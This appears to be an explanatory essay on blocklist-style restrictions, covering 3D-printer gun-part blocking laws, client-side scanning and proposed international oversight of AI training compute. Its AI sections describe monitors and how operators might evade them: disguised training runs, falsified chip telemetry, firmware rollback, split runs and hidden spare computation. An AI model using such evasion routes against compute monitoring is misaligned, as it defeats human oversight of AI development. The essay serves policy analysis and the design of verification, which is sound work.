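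California could take longer. Its Department of Justice must check by July 2027, and every quarter after that, whether ASTM has published standards. The department then has two years to write its own. Staff of the state senate's public safety committee heard that ASTM would not publish until a few months before September 2028, in which case the sales ban might not begin until 2031. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never begin.

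Earlier versions of the California bill were much stricter. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the June version would have required the state to set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, and would have made it a crime to disable the blocking technology to make guns. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that legislators removed both provisions before the final vote. They also removed exemptions for aerospace and engineering companies and for the resale of old printers. The final text bans the sale of any printer that lacks the technology, including second-hand printers unless the department adds an exception.

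### What supporters expect

Supporters point to a rapid increase in printed guns. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored the California bill, found that recoveries of such guns rose by about 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) lists recent cases, including an 18-year-old in San Jose who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom. Supporters want to stop these guns from being made at all, because a background check can't stop someone from making one at home and the police usually learn of it only afterwards.

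The broader figures are less clear because they include guns assembled from kits, and nobody has separated out the printed ones. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026) reports that US police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes and submitted them to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Senate Public Safety Committee, 2026) reports that recoveries of all untraceable homemade guns in California fell by 23% between 2021 and 2023. Printed guns may still have been increasing as kits became harder to buy.

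The laws can be useful without stopping everyone. Farrar observes in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that laws have often changed people's behaviour by removing the easy option. A teenager who downloads a well-known design and finds that the printer won't print it may give up. Banknote detection has some value for the same reason, despite its obvious gaps.

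But as with the music on Sony's CDs, one skilled person can get around the restriction and share the result with everyone. Someone who redesigns a gun part so that printers no longer recognise it can post the new file, and anybody can print it until the list is updated. How well the list keeps stopping unskilled people therefore depends on how quickly its keeper finds new files. New York's law allows the state to keep a library of gun designs, including scans of guns the police have seized, and to share it with printer makers under safeguards.

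### How well software recognises gun parts

Researchers have been building detectors for years, though opponents of print blocking often say the technology doesn't exist. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018) reported a classifier for images of printed objects that was wrong 1.84% of the time. *California* (2026), from NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, calls AB 2047 a "phantom regulation" and cites printing professionals who say nobody can build what it requires. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called print blocking unfeasible before New York passed its law.

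*C3PO* (2018) described two places to put such a detector. It could read the printer's instructions before the job started and work out the object's shape. Or cameras could watch the object grow, and the printer would stop once the software identified it as a weapon with enough confidence. The cameras would work like the run-time monitors that Schneider studied, and they wouldn't need access to the file. But they would film everything the owner printed, and the printer might have produced most of a gun part before it stopped.

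The most useful recent test is Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*. The researchers collected 28 devices that turn a Glock pistol into a machine gun. They disguised each one in several ways, such as rotating it, slightly roughening its surface, or rebuilding the surface from new pieces. They tested four detectors on about 4,000 disguised devices and 1,000 harmless objects that the detectors had not seen.

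| Detector | How it judges a model | Score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Compares the exact file with a list | 0.50 | 1 ms |
| Shape signature | Calculates how the object's surface would vibrate, like the tones of a bell | 1.0000 | 107 ms |
| Image classifier | Looks at pictures of the object from many angles | 0.9989 | 119 ms |
| Point classifier | Samples points across the surface | 0.9938 | 46 ms |

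The hash failed completely because every disguise changes the file. The shape signature did best, missing 2 of the 4,000 devices and flagging none of the harmless objects. Rotating an object or describing its surface differently doesn't change its vibrations, so these disguises have very little effect on the signature.

This is good evidence that software can recognise known parts under simple disguises, and it refutes the broadest claim, that detection is impossible. It is much weaker evidence about gun parts in general. All the harmful shapes came from 28 versions of one small device, and the researchers say that a design missing from their catalogue would go undetected. They think their methods would work on other parts, but they haven't shown it. They also didn't test the trick suggested in Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*, which is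 to attach a weapon part to a model elephant, print both as one object and cut the elephant off.

A thousand harmless objects is also a small test for a machine that has to check every print. With no false alarms in 1,000, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Suppose printer owners send a million files, 20 of which are for gun parts. At 0.3%, the printers would refuse about 3,000 harmless files. The Columbia researchers consider 0.01% a suitable target, which would still mean about 100 wrong refusals, five times the number of gun parts. Owners might accept that if a refusal only meant asking for a review, but it would be far worse if each refusal also sent their names to the police.

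### Pipes, hooks and the meaning of a gun part

Better software can't fully solve the problem of lookalike parts. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that a harmless pipe might resemble part of a gun, and that an S-shaped wall hook might resemble a part that makes a semi-automatic weapon fire continuously. A part's shape alone may not reveal what its owner will use it for. Yet New York's definition of an illegal part includes one "designed and intended" for converting a weapon, and a printer can't determine intent.

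The hard part is deciding which shapes to forbid. This differs from the difficulty in Cohen's and Rice's proofs, because an ordinary print file is a finite list of movements and a computer can work out exactly what shape it will produce. Some gun parts look like pipes or hooks, so a detector will either refuse some pipes and hooks or allow some gun parts. An exemption for film props only covers printers used for nothing else, so it won't help a hobbyist who prints a toy ray gun on the family printer.

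The coalition of technology and civil-rights groups that opposed AB 2047 also pointed out that people can print harmless-looking pieces and cut, file or join them into a gun part. No check of a single print job can prevent this. To look for such combinations across jobs, a printer would have to store a history of what its owner had made.

Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' laws but told Lieb that they are "not going to work", because criminals will change their designs or use other printers. More than 3 million 3D printers already exist worldwide, and hobbyists can build one from common components. A technical manager at Physna, which sells shape-searching software, said that the technology is ready. The Columbia results suggest that Physna is right about recognising known shapes, but they don't resolve Decker's objection that criminals will avoid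 the check.

### Whether the files have to leave the house

The privacy objection is more serious. The coalition argued that 3D printers lack the computing power to examine files themselves, so manufacturers would have to scan every job on their own servers. The manufacturers would then see everything their customers print, including medical devices and equipment for protests.

The owner's computer is powerful enough to scan files, though a cheap printer's processor may well not be. The Columbia researchers ran all their tests on a laptop, and the best detector took about a tenth of a second per file. A slicer on the owner's computer could download a list of shape signatures, check each model and send nothing back. The coalition was therefore wrong to call scanning on a manufacturer's servers the only feasible method.

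The owner could get around this arrangement by using another slicer, so the printer has to refuse instructions from any program that isn't approved. The June version of AB 2047 described a printer that would accept instructions from only one slicer, which could be the manufacturer's own. It also required the state to consider designs that would work with open-source software, provided they were at least as hard to defeat. The final law leaves the choice to the Department of Justice.

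A manufacturer might still prefer to run the check on its own servers. It could then update the list instantly and keep gun designs off millions of home computers, and it might find other uses for the data. Neither state's law forbids this. To protect privacy, legislators could require the check to run on equipment the owner controls and forbid it to send out files or results.

### Lists that nobody outside can read

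*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by fourteen security researchers including Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and Steven Bellovin, examines the general problem through client-side scanning, in which a person's own device searches its contents for forbidden material. That August, Apple had announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its online storage. If an account had about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review them and report confirmed cases. After strong criticism, Apple postponed the plan and later dropped it.

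The researchers' main concern was that the phone's owner could not tell what was on the list. The entries were hashes designed to match an image even if it had been altered, and a hash doesn't reveal the picture behind it. Nobody could publish the pictures for inspection either, since possessing them is a crime. Apple promised to include only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries, but owners would have had to trust Apple and those organisations. A government could demand entries for political images, and the phone would search for them in the same way. Green Dam's word lists show that this worry is realistic.

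They also argued that attackers could test altered images against a detector on their own devices, as malware writers do with scanners. An attacker could also make a harmless image that triggers a match and send it to an innocent person. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers had extracted its hashing method from the iPhone's software and produced pairs of different images with the same hash.

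Much of this applies to 3D printers. New York will restrict access to its library of gun designs because the files could be used to make guns, so an owner whose printer refuses to make a wall hook won't be able to see which design it resembled. Anyone with a printer can still submit altered designs until one passes, and keeping the library secret will hardly slow them down. Farrar found no current plans to extend the lists beyond guns, but reports fears that they could eventually include protest symbols, copyrighted characters or spare parts that a manufacturer wants to sell directly. Adding a shape to an existing list would be much easier than persuading every manufacturer to build a new detector.

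The printer laws are still less dangerous than Apple's plan in one important way, because they only require the printer to refuse a job, not to report it. A mistaken refusal might stop someone from printing a wall hook, while a mistaken report could start a criminal investigation. Independent auditors with legal access to the library could also confirm that every entry is a gun part and publish the number of wrong refusals, but neither law requires such an audit.

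### Which properties the ban itself forces

| Case | Inspects private material | Hides itself | Reports to others | Owner can't remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony's copy protection | Yes, the programs running on the PC | Yes | Yes, the album played | Yes, in practice |
| Green Dam | Yes, web pages, pictures and typing | No, but it hid its word lists | Not found | No, the password holder could remove it |
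| Nvidia's mining limit | Only the pattern of work on the card | No | No | Yes, until miners defeated it |
| Banknote detection in Photoshop | Yes, the image | At first | No, according to the central banks | Yes, but the owner can use another editor |
| New York's printer law | Yes, every print file | No, but access to the library is restricted | Not required | Undecided, but the standards must address circumvention |
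| California's printer law | Yes, every print file | No | Not required | Undecided, and disabling it is not a new crime |

Banning one use requires some inspection, because the machine has to distinguish the banned job from others. How much it has to inspect depends on the ban. Nvidia needed to detect only a pattern of memory use, while a printer that blocks gun parts has to examine the shape of everything its owner prints. Doctorow is right that this inspection is an intrusion, even if the result never leaves the machine.

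None of these restrictions required software to report on its users. Sony chose to have its player contact a server, and a printer maker that sends files to its own servers will have made a similar choice. A list needs updates, but the machine can download them without sending back anything about its owner. Sony also chose to hide its software. Nvidia's limit lasted longer than the secrecy of Sony's rootkit, even though everyone knew about the limit. Secrecy is easier to justify when a list's contents are dangerous or illegal to possess, but outsiders can still audit the list.

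A restriction needs to resist removal only when the computer's owner wants to do what it forbids. Parents who install a filter for their children can safely keep the power to remove it. Someone who wants to print a gun will remove the printer's check for gun parts if that is easy, so the printer has to refuse altered firmware. In practice, this means accepting only firmware signed by an approved maker. The blocklist of gun parts then depends on an allowlist of printer software. Many hobbyists who have never tried to print a gun write their own firmware to make printers faster or more accurate, and they would need the approved maker's permission to use it.

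## Overseeing AI computation by detecting what is forbidden

Some researchers and campaigners want the data centres that run AI to refuse one kind of job and carry on with all the others, much as New York and California want printers to do. They propose an authority that would ban certain computations, typically the very large training runs that produce the most capable AI models, because they fear that such models could cause a catastrophe. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements, most of which rely on controlling the chips that advanced AI needs.

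An authority can enforce a ban on certain AI computations with a blocklist. It monitors the chips for signs of the banned computations, and companies can run new kinds of jobs without asking for approval. But the authority has to find a forbidden job among many permitted ones, and the operator of the machines may be hiding it.

"Very large" usually means more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Governments have used such thresholds to impose duties, but not bans. The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US order, revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10^26. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these rules rely on figures the companies report themselves. By Nvidia's specifications, its A100 chip can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in a common number format, so 10^25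 operations would take 10,000 A100s at least 37 days.

### Training and inference on a chip

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers called weights. Using the model is called inference. A chip converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, to predict the next token, a short piece of text. This calculation is called a forward pass.

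Training starts with the same forward pass, on text whose continuation is known. A backward pass then computes how each weight contributed to the error, and an update changes the weights slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much per token as inference.

Training and other AI work both consist mostly of multiplication and addition. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give this as the basic reason why large training runs are hard to distinguish from other AI work. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running a model, but an outsider can't use this difference to tell them apart without knowing how many tokens the chip has processed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*,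 tried another simple measure, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. Of 286 set-ups that did no training, 101 had a ratio in the range typical of training.

Changes in a chip's power draw over time are more revealing. Training repeats the same cycle, and power draw dips each time the model's weights are updated, because the chip is then mostly moving numbers in and out of memory. Workload classification uses such measurements to infer what kind of job a chip is doing. The undecidability proofs are not much of an obstacle here, because the classifier measures a job that is already running.

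### Two ways to measure the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They recorded these every second during 1,404 runs on nine models of graphics processor (GPU), from laptop to data-centre chips. A learning algorithm built 400 decision trees that vote on whether a 30-second stretch of readings comes from training. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it hadn't learned from. On undisguised jobs, it was over 99% accurate on each GPU model even when it had learned only from the other eight.

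They then tested disguised training over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each one. The classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. It detected unfamiliar disguises 95.2% of the time on average, or 92.2% if the average includes disguises designed by someone who could examine an earlier version of the classifier. Those were the hardest to detect, with detection rates of only 43–87%. Before retraining, some of them had evaded the classifier up to 94% of the time. An authority would therefore have to keep copies of its classifier away from operators.

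The built-in readings could also be falsified, because the operator controls the software that collects them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on language models it had not learned from.

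Another 680 recordings contained disguised training. The classifier caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the language model, and at least 98% of the time after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule for it. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. A 69% reduction in speed would make a run take more than three times as long, which might deter a company but not necessarily a government that badly wanted the model.

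These two studies are good evidence that training leaves a physical trace that is hard to hide, but weaker evidence that this is true in data centres. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one server, while a banned run might use tens of thousands. They got their best results on jobs spread over several chips, where they caught at least 99.6% of unfamiliar disguises, so larger runs may be easier to detect, but nobody has published a test at that scale. Gargiulo and Kulp's examples of inference included only the forward passes in which a model reads a prompt, not the slower work of writing a reply.

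### A million observations

A classifier with 98.2% accuracy could still raise many false alarms in a real data centre, because most observations would be of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. If a share *s* of observations is forbidden, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.989*s* / (0.989*s* + 0.0306(1 − *s*)). The table applies this formula to a million observations, assuming for now that all training is forbidden.

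| Forbidden observations | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 494,500 | 15,300 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 98,900 | 27,540 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,890 | 30,294 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 989 | 30,569 | 3% |

In the study, 97.4% of alarms were correct, because more than half of the runs were training. If only 1 observation in 1,000 is forbidden, the same classifier produces about 31 false alarms for every correct one.

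A data centre with 10,000 chips would produce a million 30-second observations in 50 minutes. If each alarm took an hour to check, one inspector would need about 16 years of work to check the alarms from those 50 minutes. The authority could require stronger evidence before the classifier raises an alarm, but the classifier would then miss more training.

A detector would do better to combine observations, since a banned run lasts for weeks and uses many chips at once. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. During a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Their detector follows this rhythm even as it drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised runs in any five-minute window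 and wrongly flagged 1% of windows without a large run.

A day has 288 such windows, so an authority that responded to every flagged one would have about three false alarms a day at each data centre. Kimpson and colleagues instead added up the evidence from successive windows and raised an alarm only when the total was very unlikely to be due to chance. This method produced 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. At that rate, an authority watching 1,000 data centres would have one or two false alarms a day, which inspectors could handle. The detector still caught 87% of runs within a day under the most effective disguise they found. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model equally well.

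The improvement depends on the errors being mostly independent. If a permitted job resembles training all day, watching it for longer makes a false alarm more likely. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some ordinary inference, such as running a model on a large batch of stored material, may have a similar rhythm. They also had no measurements from a real data centre to check their simulation against.

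Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a classifier on a real H200 GPU. The classifier raised an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows looked like training. It still raised three false alarms in less than half an hour of inference, or 6.3 an hour, and none in more than eight hours when the chip was idle. The inference test was too short to give a reliable rate, but false alarms at anything like that rate across 10,000 chips would overwhelm inspectors.

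### Correct alarms about permitted training

Another problem with the million observations is that the classifiers recognise training of any size, including a hospital adapting a small model to its own records or a student training one on a single graphics card. An authority that bans only very large runs would allow both.

Suppose that 200,000 of the million observations are of permitted training and 1,000 are of a banned run. The classifier would raise about 223,000 alarms, of which only 989, about 1 in 226, would concern the banned run. Nearly 198,000 would correctly identify training that was permitted, so a more accurate classifier would hardly help.

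The authority therefore has to work out which chips are training the same model and add up their work over weeks or months. A power meter is a poor tool for this. The energy an operation takes varies with the number format and the data, so the same electricity bill can cover very different amounts of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to exclude, using measurements from A100s. In the worst case it was 116% of everything the machine could do in the number format its operator had declared. (The figure can exceed 100% because some formats run faster than others.)

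With the tightest extra restrictions considered, the hidden share fell to 5.9%. That is a large improvement, but 10,000 A100s can do almost 10^26 operations in a year, and 5.9% of that is more than half of the EU's threshold.

An alarm can therefore only start an inquiry. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't show that anyone has broken the agreement. For AI chips, inspectors might first check whether the alarm persists and how many other chips show the same pattern. They could then ask the operator for an explanation, and read the code if the explanation wasn't convincing. Scher and Thiergart note that reading code needs no new technology, but it would expose some of the most valuable secrets a company or government has. Operators would accept yearly code inspections much more readily than hourly ones.

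### Slowing the links between chips

An authority could avoid much of this by making large training runs infeasible. A model too big to train quickly on one group of chips has to be trained on many groups at once, which must constantly exchange updates to the model. Inference needs far less communication between groups, because each group can process requests separately. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

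One worked example uses Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send a 16-bit correction for every weight, or about 810 gigabytes, every 6.2 seconds. That is about 131 gigabytes a second, and the pod would receive as much in return. For inference, a pod might read 40,000 tokens a second at 17 bits each, or 85 kilobytes a second, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

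The real margin is much smaller because researchers have found ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a 10,000-fold reduction was probably possible, which would lower the requirement to about 13 megabytes a second, or 150 times what inference needs. They suggested limiting each direction to one megabit a second, compared with 400 gigabits a second on a normal fast link. This would leave enough for text inference but make even low-communication training about 100 times slower, so a run planned for 100 days would take about 27 years.

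Inspectors could enforce the limit by checking cables and network equipment and watching them with cameras. They would not need to see code or interpret power readings, so there would be no statistical false alarms. The limit also takes account of size, which the classifiers don't. A pod of 128 A100s running at full speed for a year could do about an eighth of the operations in the EU's threshold, so small training runs could continue inside it. Pods of newer, faster chips would have to be smaller.

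But the limit also slows harmless work. A permitted run on 1,000 chips would need an exemption, and so might a service that produces images or video. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days under the limit, so the equipment would need a switch that allows occasional fast transfers, perhaps every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to watch the switch. Like the 100-step rule for programs, the limit is stricter than the ban it enforces but much easier to check.

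The main threat to link limits is further progress in reducing the communication that training needs. Scher and Thiergart presented their numbers as an illustration. Another hundredfold reduction would bring the communication needed for training close to that needed for inference, and the authority then couldn't lower the limit much further without slowing inference too.

### What the authority would need

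Detection requires four things that aren't easy to provide: a stable definition of which runs are forbidden, sensors that the operator can't falsify, inspectors, and a classifier that somebody keeps retraining.

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that once covered only a few models soon covers many. Meanwhile, better methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. If the authority lowers the threshold in response, more organisations can break the ban and the authority has to watch more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. They estimate that satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000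 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, and the authority can't use sensors to monitor chips it hasn't found.

Built-in sensors need a lot of protection. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the operator can't alter the readings on the chip, replace them on the way to the authority, or install a different classifier. They propose tamper-resistant hardware, signed readings and a secure boot process for the monitoring software. As with the 3D printers, the blocklist would depend on an allowlist, here of approved monitoring programs.

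An external probe doesn't rely on the chip's software, but someone has to install it on site, and the operator must not be able to tamper with it. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-resistant cameras. The probe's readings reveal fairly little, since they contain no code, weights or user data. In that way the design resembles Nvidia's mining limit more than Green Dam. But the probe doesn't stop the job, so unlike the mining limit, it has to report to an outsider.

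Retraining most resembles running an antivirus company, because the authority would have to keep collecting examples of new disguises. Training a classifier on disguised jobs can also make it worse at recognising honest work. Kimpson took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on recordings of a different model reading prompts, which is ordinary inference. The original version misclassified 2.4% of the recordings as training, while the version also trained on disguised jobs misclassified all of them.

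That was one small model on one chip, but it shows why an authority can't take a classifier from a laboratory and install it everywhere. The authority would need examples of permitted work from each data centre, and new ones whenever an operator changed its models or software. Someone would also have to confirm that the examples were permitted work, which is part of the job a blocklist was supposed to avoid.

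### When training is mostly inference

All of these detectors assume that training and inference are separate and that training is the dangerous one, but both assumptions have become less reliable. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt many problems, scoring the attempts, and updating the weights to favour the successful ones. The attempts are inference, and they can take much more computation than the updates.

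Suppose a developer spends 90% of a project's computation on generating attempts and 10% on learning from them. A perfect classifier would classify a tenth of the chips' time as training. Whether the project exceeds a threshold may then depend on whether the attempts count as training, which a sensor cannot determine. Scher and Thiergart acknowledged in 2024 that link limits would have the same problem if developers came to spend most of their computation producing material for a model to learn from. The pods could produce it at full speed, and the limit would slow only the updates.

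A finished model can also do more if it gets more computation during use (inference), for example to work through a problem at length or to try many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses this extra computation. A ban on large training runs would miss the model trained with less computation. The EU's threshold, the former US one and Britain's voluntary code attach no obligations to inference.

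The authority could extend its ban to some kinds of inference, but it would face the same difficulty as blocking gun parts on a printer without also blocking pipes. The same model on the same chips could be used to design a vaccine or a weapon, and the power draw might look identical. To tell them apart, the authority would have to know which model was running and what people were asking it to do, which is far more intrusive than measuring power draw. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that 15 already use technology in commercial service, but that none was adequate against a capable government running the model on its own machines.

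## Overseeing AI computation by approving what is declared

An authority could ask data centre operators to declare everything their chips do, instead of searching for forbidden jobs. An operator might declare that 2,000 chips are answering customers' questions with a particular model. The authority checks the declaration and treats any computing that doesn't match a permitted declaration as a possible violation. This is default deny for AI chips, because a job that nobody has declared and approved counts as forbidden even if it is harmless.

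The authority can enforce this rule before or after a job runs. Beforehand, the chips can block unapproved jobs, much as an iPhone blocks an unsigned app. Afterwards, the operator can show that permitted jobs account for nearly all the work the chips could have done. Blocking jobs requires hardware that mostly doesn't exist yet, while checking them afterwards requires less new hardware but much more access to the operator's secrets.

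### Licences for chips and signatures for jobs

The simplest kind of permission covers a chip rather than a job. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit controls something the chip can't work without, such as a switch that routes data. Each also has an allowance, which starts at zero when the chip is turned on. To raise it, the owner sends the authority a random number generated by the circuit. The authority returns a licence signed for that number, and the circuit checks the signature before raising the allowance. The allowance falls with every operation, and when it reaches zero, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls. The owner can't use a licence twice because each one works for only one random number.

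The licences expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has hidden and disconnected from the internet. To use such a chip without a licence, a thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the rest of the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up only about 0.5% of a chip like Nvidia's H100. But a licence doesn't show what the chip is doing, so the authority needs other evidence, such as an inspection, to decide whether to renew it. The chip can also run a forbidden job until its licence expires.

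Scher and Thiergart describe a finer control, in which the authority signs each job and the chip runs only signed jobs. This is close to code signing on a phone, and it has the same problem with interpreters. One training program can produce a small model or a very large one, depending on its settings and data, so the signature would have to cover those too. The authority would also have to understand the job before signing it, which may be difficult without seeing the operator's methods.

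The authority could instead restrict the chip's firmware to approved functions. The firmware might block training on more than 16 chips at once, or allow training only for models the authority has approved. It would also have to stop the owner from reinstalling an older version without the restriction. BlackLotus used an older version in this way to get around a repaired Windows start-up program. The H100 appears to have some protection against reinstalling older firmware, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it is strong enough.

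### Why approved functions are easier to enforce

Scher and Thiergart write that the choice between an allow list and a disallow list for firmware restrictions "likely affects feasibility", and the effect appears large by their own estimates. An allowlist entry might be as specific as running one version of Meta's Llama model on one type of Nvidia server, using the exact code the authority issues. They rate this as moderately feasible and estimate 2 to 5 years of development. A blocklist might forbid the backward pass, a step needed for training but not for inference. They rate the feasibility of this as low, estimate 2 to 15 years, and add that it may be impossible.

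Banning the backward pass is difficult because it uses much the same arithmetic as permitted work, so a developer could write it in a form the chip doesn't recognise. To prevent this, the authority would probably have to enforce an allowlist of software, replacing the existing AI software with approved libraries and stopping developers from writing code outside them.

These ratings are informed guesses from November 2024, but the reasoning behind them is sound. The allowlist is easier to enforce because the chip only has to recognise code that the authority issued. But it delays permitted work, because an operator has to wait for another entry on the list before serving a new model or fixing a fault in the code.

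### A supervising processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a FlexHEG that could apply many different rules. It consists of an AI chip and a "guarantee" processor in a sealed enclosure. Everything going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt, sign or block it. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It can also be built to respond by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the AI chip.

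The guarantee processor could produce stronger attestations. A group of FlexHEGs could certify, for example, that a training run used fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the code. They could also block a large run from starting without a current licence.

The chip's owner, a government or a quorum of states (a minimum number that must agree) could set the rules. As with Secure Boot, the same hardware can protect owners or override their decisions, depending on who holds the keys. For example, the guarantee processor could require new firmware every three months and stop the chip if none arrives. This would let the authority fix faults and change the rules, but it would also give whoever signs the firmware power over every chip.

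Petrie and colleagues want the device's whole design to be open source and its supply chain monitored, so that rival states can trust it. Scher and Thiergart thought one version, built to fit around existing chips, could be designed and tested in less than two years. The enclosure would be the hard part, since it would have to resist tampering by a government that owns the building and has plenty of time.

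### Repeating a sample of the work

An authority can check a declared training run without special chips by repeating part of it. The operator keeps the code, the data, the starting random numbers and regular copies of the model's weights. An inspector chooses two consecutive copies, and a trusted data centre repeats the training between them. If the result matches the second copy, that stretch of the declared run is probably genuine.

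If a share *p* of the stretches is false, checking *k* random stretches catches at least one of the false ones with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the operator has invented 100 of them, repeating 50 random stretches takes 5% of the original computing and has more than a 99% chance of exposing the fraud. If only one stretch is false, the chance is 5%.

An operator could also split a banned run into many small declared ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring every run to start from random weights that the inspector can recreate. This would expose a run that secretly continued another. It would also rule out honest work that starts from an existing model, so such work would need its own declaration.

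The trusted data centre is harder to provide than the sampling. It would handle some of a company's or government's most sensitive code and data, and ideally report only whether the declaration was true. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing one would take one to six years. In the meantime, they suggest strictly limiting the data that can leave the building and using staff who have little contact with the outside world.

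### When 97% is not enough

Repeating a job can show that it happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. The operator also needs compute accounting, which means comparing the verified work with everything the chips could have done and showing that the remaining capacity is too small for a forbidden job.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 4×10^14 operations a second. In 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), they perform about 10^25 operations. If inspectors verify 97% of this work, about 3×10^23 operations remain unverified.

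Whether that is too much depends on the ban. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute argues that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. The draft bans training a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or further training an existing model with more than 10^23. It requires approval for any run above 10^22 operations.

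The unexplained 3×10^23 operations are less than a third of the limit for a new model, but three times the limit for improving an existing one and 31 times the level that needs approval. At the same rate, unexplained operations would pass the limit for a new model in just over three months. The table shows how much of the data centre's work inspectors would have to verify to keep the unexplained part below each limit.

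| Limit in the draft | Over 30 days | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24, ban on training a new model | 90.4% | 99.2% |
| 10^23, ban on further training of an existing model | 99.0% | 99.92% |
| 10^22, approval needed | 99.90% | 99.992% |

A data centre ten times as large could leave only a tenth of these shares unexplained. The operator has to account for nearly everything here, whereas a detector can succeed by noticing one sign of a banned run. Inspectors can account for some of the computation without repeating jobs, by counting chips that were switched off and chips whose outside links were too slow for them to join a large run.

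The calculation also assumes that a chip does only one thing at a time. An H100 can do at most about 9.9×10^14 operations a second in a common number format, so a chip doing 4×10^14 may have room for a hidden job. Inefficiency in the declared job can also leave room for one. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations might use 1.5×10^25. An operator who found a way to avoid the repetition but still declared it would have 5×10^24 operations left over, five times the draft's limit for a new model.

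### Recording everything that enters or leaves

An operator might also invent job records later to account for computing it used for something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would make this much harder. It sits on every link between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world, hashes the data passing in both directions, and sends only the hashes to the authority, while the operator keeps the data. The authority can later pick any hash and demand the matching data, which a secure facility compares with the declared jobs. If the operator has changed the data since, it no longer matches the hash.

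The two sides don't have to trust the same processor. Optical splitters, which passively divide the light in a fibre, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. The device also rewrites the parts of each message that could hide information and adjusts the message's timing. Both sides supply the random numbers for this, and each has to commit to its own before seeing the other's.

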